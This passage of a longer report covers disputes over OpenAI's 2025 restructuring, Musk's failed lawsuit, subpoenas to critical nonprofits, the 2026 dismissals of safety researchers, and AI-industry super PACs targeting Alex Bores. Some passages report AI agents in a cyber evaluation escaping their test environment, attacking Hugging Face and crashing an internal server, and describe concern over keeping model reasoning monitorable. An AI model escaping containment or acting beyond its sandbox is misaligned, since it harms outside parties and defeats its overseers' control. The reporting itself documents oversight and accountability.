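Two other groups objected at about the same time as the open letter. One was a group of twelve former employees, who asked a federal judge on 11 April to let them file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who also signed the open letter, filed the request for them. The former employees accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them, and described nonprofit control as a "fundamental safeguard". Five of the twelve later signed the open letter.

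The other group was a coalition of more than 50 Californian nonprofits, foundations and labour organisations, later known as EyesOnOpenAI. Its 9 April petition to Bonta was largely about money. The coalition wanted the state to value the charity's assets and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. Someone with no opinion about AGI could support that demand, because the same question arises whenever a charity gives up a valuable business.

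### OpenAI's defence

On 15 May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers replied to the coalition's petition rather than the open letter, but most of their arguments applied to all three groups. They argued that OpenAI could not fulfil its mission without far more capital. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, while Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. The lawyers said that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it couldn't offer them ordinary shares, and that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would end up with AGI.

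Lovely pointed out that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted. Both accounts could be true, since some investors may have refused while others competed for a place. But OpenAI clearly had enough willing investors then.

The lawyers also denied that OpenAI had misused charitable property. They said the charity's assets were mainly its stakes in the for-profit subsidiary. According to them, the charity had received a stake in 2019 in return for property of equal value, based on an independent valuation, and still owned that stake. They compared OpenAI to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that also controls a for-profit company. This was a better answer to the charge that somebody had taken the charity's money than to the open letter, whose signatories cared mainly about control.

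### Did the critics serve Musk's interests?

OpenAI's lawyers wrote that its "most powerful detractors", many of whom stood to profit if it faltered, had "sponsored a false narrative". They added that the coalition's legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, took this as an accusation that the coalition's members were working with Musk. OpenAI later used subpoenas to pursue similar suspicions.

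If true, the accusation would support a version of the partial alliance, in which campaigners help one lab against another. Musk had commercial reasons to obstruct OpenAI, since he owned a competitor and had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's controlling interest in February 2025. Bonta's office refused to join his lawsuit that April. The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reports that the office thought Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Yet Bonta kept investigating the restructuring, so he evidently thought the objections deserved attention whatever Musk's motives were.

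The twelve former employees came closest to helping Musk, because their brief supported his side in court. In Yandle's terms, they could be the Baptists and Musk the bootlegger, since both wanted the same ruling and Musk stood to profit from it. But the ruling would have burdened one large lab and helped its competitors, including other large labs, which is very different from the cartel Andreessen predicted.

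The coalition had a weaker connection to Musk. Its petition cited his bid as a guide to what the nonprofit was worth, and OpenAI said this was relying on a sham. The open letter had the least in common with him, because it argued that no price can compensate for lost control, which also rules out selling control to Musk.

The letter's organisers told Lovely that none of their signatories worked for a competitor of OpenAI and that they had received no money from one. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Goldman that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, but the organisers replied that none of the signatories did. Jobs and funding would be the most obvious signs of a rival's influence. The organisers' statement doesn't rule out informal contacts, but OpenAI's lawyers offered too little evidence for their accusation.

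### What the attorneys general obtained

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after the open letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The campaigners can't claim all the credit, because Jennings had been reviewing the plan since October 2024. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The letter's organisers were not satisfied with the new plan because they thought it would abolish the profit caps and still put the other five safeguards at risk.

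The attorneys general negotiated for another five months, and OpenAI completed the deal on 28 October 2025, after both had agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

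Delaware's statement and the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the conditions. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission and meet Bonta's office regularly. Bonta also obtained a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in California, which had more to do with jobs and taxes than with the charity's purpose.

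Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the new structure with the old one and finds that two of the six safeguards survived, at least on paper. The company's board must have an independent majority, although the board itself decides who counts as independent. OpenAI also kept the charter containing its promise to help a safety-conscious competitor, but the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

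Two more survived in a narrower form. The mission still comes before profit, but only in decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general can still enforce the nonprofit directors' duties and the new conditions, but those duties cover much less because the nonprofit no longer manages the business.

The restructuring removed the profit caps and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI. In place of the caps, the Foundation received its larger stake, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The organisers worried that this right would reward the nonprofit for favouring speed when caution might be better for the public.

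They said the deal went against OpenAI's mission but was a "substantial improvement" on the original plan. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". He overlooked the directors' dismissal of Altman in 2023, but that hardly helps OpenAI's case because the decision lasted only days. Except for Kolter, the same people sat on both boards.

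### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had sued in 2024, wanted a court to undo the for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). By then, the leaders of two frontier labs were each asking the authorities to act against the other, which is hard to reconcile with a united industry.

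The court never ruled on the main question in the case, which was whether OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust and then broken it. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that on 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing. According to The Decoder's (2026) description of the verdict form, the jurors answered questions only about the deadline. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed Musk's claims.

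Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His appeal may fail, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The judge had said that when the time limit for suing ran out was a factual question, and that substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

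Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show that the advocates were wrong. The open letter relied on the powers of the attorneys general, who had already used those powers to change the restructuring.

### The first year under the conditions

The trial also produced the best public evidence of whether the conditions work. Kolter testified that his safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. This partly answers Weissman, although Kolter didn't explain what had worried the committee.

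Other evidence was less favourable. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026) wrote to ask Bonta to revisit the deal. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, says that documents from the case showed that director Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI's lawyers had listed D'Angelo among the nonprofit's independent directors, and OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the deal.

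The hardest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had escaped their test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In September the letter's organisers published Not for Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's compliance. They reported that staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

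They judged OpenAI to be compliant, or presumably compliant, with most of the conditions, but marked three as "potentially noncompliant": the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the independence of the company's board. "Potentially" is the right word because nobody outside OpenAI knew what the safety committee had heard about the earlier warnings, and a careless decision is not necessarily made to benefit shareholders.

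The deal also required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed the appointment as closer to a "PR move" than proactive governance. Filling a required seat on the board that supervises the company is not an agreement about legislation, though a critic of the safety movement might see an advocate joining the company he was supposed to oppose.

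California sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

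Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a judge could find against OpenAI without deciding whether it had kept its October 2025 promises. But the allegation about subpoenas concerns one of those promises, which was to give his office "timely information about its operations". If Bonta is right, the regular meetings have not been enough to get that information.

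### Trust and regulation

This dispute is very hard to reconcile with a coordinated alliance between OpenAI and the safety advocates. The advocates tried to stop a transaction on which billions of dollars of OpenAI's funding depended. They also urged the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to demand internal analyses that secret allies would have wanted to keep private.

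The dispute has almost no bearing on whether OpenAI and safety advocates separately support the same laws. OpenAI backed the Illinois safety law a year after the open letter, while still disagreeing with the letter's organisers about who should run the company.

The dispute over the restructuring also involved OpenAI's lobbying. One reason the open letter gave for distrusting OpenAI was that the company had claimed to support AI regulation while privately lobbying against it. When the organisers reviewed the final deal, they regretted that the rule putting the mission before profit didn't explicitly cover lobbying. They evidently thought that OpenAI's lobbying served its shareholders at the public's expense, which suggests that they didn't see the company as an ally.

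The former employees seem to fit only part of Andreessen's prediction that sincere reformers would be used and discarded. They had joined OpenAI believing in its structure and turned against the company when it tried to dismantle that structure, and some of them felt betrayed. But they had trusted OpenAI to restrain itself through its own charter. For Andreessen's theory to apply, they would also need to have helped the company win rules against its competitors, and neither the letter nor OpenAI's reply to the coalition gives any sign that they had.

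Encode, Kokotajlo, Hinton, Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had all opposed OpenAI's position on SB 1047, so this fight was not wholly independent of that one. The restructuring fight still adds evidence against an alliance because the subject was different, OpenAI had more at stake, and many of the new signatories were known for their work in economics and corporate law rather than AI safety.

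## Has OpenAI retaliated against its critics?

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI withdrew the threat once it became public. Some of the former employees who fought the company's restructuring in 2025 would have taken a much bigger risk by speaking out a year earlier. In 2025 nonprofit groups accused OpenAI of using subpoenas to intimidate them, and in October 2026 three safety researchers said it had dismissed them for putting safety first. OpenAI denies both accusations. Companies often issue subpoenas and dismiss people for ordinary reasons, so the disputes are mostly about motive.

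### The exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. The blog post *OpenAI: Exodus* described their departures as part of "a larger pattern" and listed other safety researchers who had left in the previous six months. Most of those researchers had said little in public about why they left.

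A few days later, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported one likely reason for their silence. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to reveal that this restriction existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned as part of their pay. For many people it was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the letter attacking OpenAI's position on SB 1047, refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

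OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that departing workers had already earned. This differs from the common practice of offering departing workers extra money for their silence, because they can turn that offer down.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any company document, that he had not known about it, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published internal papers that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. Altman had signed incorporation documents in 2023 that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, who later wrote OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to accept a release within 60 days or lose the equity. Altman may have been telling the truth, since executives sign many long documents they haven't studied,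 but the threat was evidently company policy and not the work of one lawyer.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise in return. OpenAI could still put pressure on critics by excluding them from share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so former staff could usually sell only in sales that the company organised. In June OpenAI said it would treat current and former employees equally in such sales.

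A court might not have enforced the original agreements, but few employees would have risked millions of dollars to find out. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise, ruled against severance agreements with broad bans on criticism. But the ruling was based on workers' right to act together, so it may not have covered a researcher who simply thought the company was being reckless. A California law protects people who disclose unlawful conduct at work, but reckless research is not necessarily unlawful.

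OpenAI's concession also left confidentiality rules in place. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that such rules stopped them from voicing their concerns. They asked AI companies to accept criticism about risk, create an anonymous way to report it, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories called the company reckless without giving many details. The complaint was partly fair, but the signatories said they were under confidentiality agreements, and giving more details could have breached them.

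The charge of an alliance first spread in May and June 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for licences and Andreessen published his essay. Few former employees were criticising OpenAI in public at the time, so an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the company was on good terms with the people most worried about AI. Some former employees may have kept quiet because the exit agreements threatened their equity.

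### Subpoenas to nonprofit groups

In 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from organisations that had criticised it. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and in American civil cases it can go to people who are not parties to the case. NBC News counted at least seven nonprofits that received one:

- Encode, a sponsor of SB 53
- The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies
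- the San Francisco Foundation, which helped lead the coalition that petitioned California's attorney general about the charity's assets
- the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI
- Ekō, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose founder helped organise the open letter against the restructuring
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which had backed a California bill to block the restructuring.

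Most of these groups had opposed the restructuring at issue in Musk's case. Encode had also filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) supporting some of Musk's arguments.

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received his subpoena in August 2025, while the legislature was still debating SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered it as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill. Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them all. He didn't say so until Newsom had signed SB 53, because he didn't want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill.

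Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, gave a similar account. Someone came to his door in Oklahoma with a subpoena demanding every text, email and document about OpenAI's governance and investors. He said that if OpenAI had just asked about Musk's money, he would gladly have answered "man I wish". In his view, complying with the subpoena would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed the restructuring. Johnston also said that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project because of the subpoena. If so, the subpoena hurt the group before any court had considered whether it was justified.

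Kwon defended the subpoenas on 10 October 2025, the day Calvin went public. He said Encode's decision to support Musk in court and funding it had not "fully disclosed" raised legitimate questions, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He added that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit, and published what he said were all the document requests.

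This is a reasonable explanation for asking Encode about Musk, who owned a competing lab, had tried to buy control of OpenAI and was suing it. Some suspicion about the other groups was also understandable, since Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But the explanation covers only part of what OpenAI demanded. OpenAI didn't need everything Calvin had written about a state safety bill to find out who funded Encode, and Kwon's best point, that Encode had supported Musk in court, did not apply to the Midas Project.

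OpenAI was also lobbying Newsom that August to soften SB 53, so Encode, which had only three full-time employees, had to deal with the company's lawyers while trying to get the bill passed. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, said it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you". OpenAI's lawyers may not have intended any of this, but they could have asked the narrower question while burdening everyone much less.

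Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", after saying he was possibly risking his whole career. He agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI could fight Musk on the public record and work productively on bills such as SB 53 without becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Altman, also accused the company of dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work.

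Encode told OpenAI that it would hand over no documents because Musk did not fund it. OpenAI had not replied when Calvin spoke to Goldman. It could have asked a judge to order compliance, and would have had good reason to do so promptly if it was convinced that it was about to expose a rival's secret campaign. OpenAI may have been satisfied by the denial, or busy with the rest of the case. Its silence at that stage suggests that Calvin's messages about SB 53 were not essential to its defence, but doesn't prove that the subpoena was a pretext.

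By October 2025, OpenAI had offered little evidence that Musk was behind the nonprofits. An amicus brief shows that Encode agreed with some of Musk's legal arguments, but this means at most that they separately supported some of the same positions. The claim that they had a partial alliance would need evidence of funding or joint planning.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped OpenAI investigate its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack independently. METR published its findings in late August.

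CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. The company did not say publicly what each person had done.

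Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in which they described three different situations.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter argues that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

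Balesni had been working with other AI companies on commitments to keep their models "monitorable". Researchers can often see what a model is planning by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, and they fear that new designs will make this impossible. Balesni said board members and senior executives knew of his work, that he checked with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

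Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. By her account, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

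The dispute is largely about what OpenAI's rules were and only partly about what the three did. They agree that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared material with outsiders and that Wang opened an email not meant for her. If OpenAI's policies clearly banned this conduct, the company had a lawful reason to act, though dismissal might still have been harsh. If the policies were still changing, as Korbak and colleagues say, "clear policies" is the wrong description. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing the rules that applied in August. It may have been reluctant to discuss former employees' conduct in detail, which is common and often sensible, but this leaves the central claim in its statement unsupported.

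The three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about OpenAI's latest model, Astra, and the difficulty of monitoring it. They said the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor. Rumours about a board-level memo were also circulating, and the three complained that they had had no chance to respond because nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

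Balesni went further than the joint letter, writing that OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". This is possible but hard to establish, since the company gave each of the three a different reason and may have been responding to three separate events. It would also be hard to tell whether OpenAI was reacting to safety concerns or protecting secrets, because a researcher who tells outsiders about a dangerous model both raises a safety concern and reveals valuable information.

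Wang pointed out that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The most similar earlier case was that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024. *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn* discusses his version of events, which he gave in a podcast interview. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He said he had shared a document on safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by warning board members about poor security. OpenAI said his concerns had not led to his departure. Two disputes about drafts and outside researchers, more than two years apart, suggest at least that OpenAI had not made clear to its safety staff what they could share.

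### Did OpenAI stop working with METR?

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to restrict outside evaluators. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have.

The first fear turned out to be unfounded. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four "embedded assessors", including METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. If OpenAI had dismissed Korbak because it regarded METR as an enemy, it would probably not have invited METR to work inside the company six weeks later.

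The second fear was better founded. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI was admitting them voluntarily. But he concluded that the programme did not give them employee-level access, and that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from its September pledge. He hoped the pilot would be a step towards fulfilling it.

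OpenAI may therefore have wanted outside evaluation, but with more control over what evaluators learned and how. This would explain why it dismissed METR's main technical contact and later reached an agreement with METR. That motive is less sinister than punishing someone for caring about safety, but acting on it would still discourage the informal cooperation that Korbak and colleagues considered essential.

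### Could the hostility have been staged?

OpenAI's exit agreements can't have been part of a conflict staged for the public, because staff were not allowed to mention them. The agreements show that OpenAI expected some departing employees to criticise it and was prepared to threaten their savings to prevent this. The practice continued until a journalist exposed it.

The subpoenas are also difficult to explain as part of a staged conflict. If OpenAI and Encode had been planning legislation together, the messages about SB 53 that OpenAI demanded would probably have shown it. Those messages could have reached Musk's lawyers, who would have had a strong reason to publish them. The demand makes sense if OpenAI believed that nothing Encode might hand over would hurt it. Calvin called the episode the "most stressful period of my professional life", and OpenAI's own head of mission alignment publicly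 criticized the company.

OpenAI lost three experienced researchers when it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The dismissals are weaker evidence about an alliance with campaigners, because the three were not campaigning against the company. They were proud of working there, and in their letter they ask it to return to its old culture. Their careers also show how closely the labs and the safety world overlap. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had come from an independent evaluator.

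Critics of the safety movement could reasonably point to Balesni's work in particular. He was helping rival companies agree on limits to the design of their models, and he believed senior people at OpenAI supported this. Such an agreement can reduce competition, even if its purpose is safety. If OpenAI dismissed him partly for this work, it was pulling back from cooperation, but the work had been going on inside the company until then.

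The subpoenas also did not stop OpenAI from backing the Illinois safety law less than a year after a deputy came to Calvin's house. They are therefore strong evidence against a coordinated alliance but only weak evidence against parallel support.

The three disputes also all involve OpenAI. They can't show how Google, Meta or xAI treated their critics, and they give no reason to doubt a partial alliance with Anthropic. But in July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained promises not to criticise it, and said that Anthropic would not enforce them.

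## Whom did the industry's super PACs target, and with what result?

The disputes over exit agreements, subpoenas and dismissals all involved OpenAI, but the 2026 elections involved more of the industry. Investors and technology executives promised more than $100 million to a political network called Leading the Future. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, spent even more to help him.

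Both networks work mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns.

### Fairshake's method

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes that strategy as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending on allies or potential allies in both parties.

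A super PAC can afford to attack only a few candidates, so it relies on other politicians seeing what happens to them and fearing the same. Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who lost his Senate seat in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake took credit almost immediately, announcing that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate".

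A reputation for winning makes the threat more frightening, and White explains that Fairshake inflated its reputation by spreading fairly small sums over many races that its candidates were always going to win. After the 2026 elections, a spokesman told an industry newsletter that Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Brown also returned to the Senate that year, although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him. Leading the Future's founders had adopted the method in 2025, after his defeat but before his return.

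### The network and its aims

Leading the Future launched on 25 August 2025. Its press release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), named its main supporters:

- Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna
- Ron Conway, the investor who had apparently lobbied against SB 1047
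- Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir
- Perplexity, an AI search company.

The release described the group as "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators", but none of the companies it named was a frontier lab.

The network said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI, along with politicians who supported them. It says it accepts regulation as long as Congress takes the lead, but in practice it wanted one national framework that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's political groups also aimed to defeat lawmakers who pushed for tougher rules.

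Leading the Future worked in both parties. One of its two leaders, Zac Moffatt, runs a firm that has served most of the Republican leadership in Congress. The other, Josh Vlasto, used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that opposes the network, says Vlasto also helped lead Fairshake. Leading the Future funds Think Big, a super PAC that supports Democrats, and American Mission, one that supports Republicans. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each received $10 million from Leading the Future in the second quarter of 2026.

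The network also includes Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs ads about policy instead of candidates and does not have to disclose its donors. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), its purpose is to promote federal rather than state regulation.

### Was OpenAI behind it?

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. According to federal records cited by Gizmodo, Greg and Anna Brockman each gave it $12.5 million in 2025 and gave the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. The two venture capitalists thus gave two thirds of the $75 million that Leading the Future received from these four people.

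The venture capitalists' share has little bearing on whether the labs and the advocates are allies. Andreessen had accused them of being allies, so it is no surprise that he spent money against a safety law's author. Brockman's money is more relevant because he helps run one of the companies Andreessen seems to have been accusing.

OpenAI says the money was Brockman's own. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, the company said it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It denied directing Leading the Future or having "visibility into their operations", and said that no outside political group represented its views.

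Transformer, a publication on AI policy, soon questioned how complete this account was. Its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* points out that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the network. People in AI policy circles believed he had also picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. In May, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, had texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say".

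Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane had been consulted at the start but was no longer involved.

Leamer may have meant Brockman when he wrote "OpenAI". He also said that Leading the Future funded his group, so Brockman's money could have reached it without a direct donation. In that case, OpenAI's denial would be accurate, though outsiders can't check it because Build American AI keeps its donors secret. OpenAI's claim to have no visibility into the network is harder to accept, since its president was one of the largest donors and its head of global affairs helped start it.

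OpenAI's staff were divided over Brockman's network. Transformer reports that employees pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported in July that seven employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter the network. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give another $25 million and had called the matter "so much of a distraction".

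The network's main donors also increasingly disagreed on policy. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois safety bill, after OpenAI did. The American Innovators Network, another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Transformer described a growing problem for Leading the Future, which had to satisfy both an investment firm hostile to state laws and an OpenAI executive whose company now supported some of them.

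### Meta's money in state races

At about the time Leading the Future launched, Meta confirmed that it was forming its own super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. According to Particle News, Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars supporting AI-friendly candidates.

Meta's support for friendly candidates is more direct evidence about a frontier lab than Brockman's donations, because there is no question of whether an executive was acting for his employer. Meta also chose the level of government where safety advocates had been most successful. Still, helping friendly candidates is less hostile than attacking the author of a bill, and a company of Meta's size has many other reasons to want friendly politicians in Sacramento.

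Chenoweth (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that groups on both sides of the regulation debate eventually spent money on state races. The largest known battle between them, however, was over a seat in Congress.

### Why Alex Bores?

On 17 November 2025, the heads of Leading the Future named Bores as their first target. He had worked in technology for nearly a decade before joining the New York State Assembly, and was running for the seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The seat, New York's 12th congressional district, covers a wealthy and very Democratic part of Manhattan. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025) quotes their complaint that Bores had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI.

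Bores (2026), in *Alex Bores*, an article for The Nation, recalls that the network first pledged to spend "millions" against him and, three weeks later, at least $10 million. He writes that its founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him. He predicted that if they won, "a chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office.

The timing supports Bores's view that the network wanted to warn other politicians. Leading the Future named him as a target about a month before Governor Hochul and the legislature agreed to weaken the RAISE Act, so the announcement may also have been meant to influence those talks. But it kept spending millions of dollars against him after the talks ended, although it had gone along with the amended version of his bill, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. It had opposed the original version. By June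 2026 it had endorsed the law.

The network may have targeted Bores to punish him for acting without the industry's consent, or because it feared he would write a stronger federal law. Bores believed both. Either way, the conflict was more than a temporary disagreement over the wording of one bill.

Besides the advertisements about the RAISE Act, some attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use. Bores says he left the company during Trump's first term over concerns about that work. Immigration enforcement probably mattered more to Democratic primary voters than AI safety reports did. The criticism was odd coming from this network, since one of its founding donors had co-founded Palantir.

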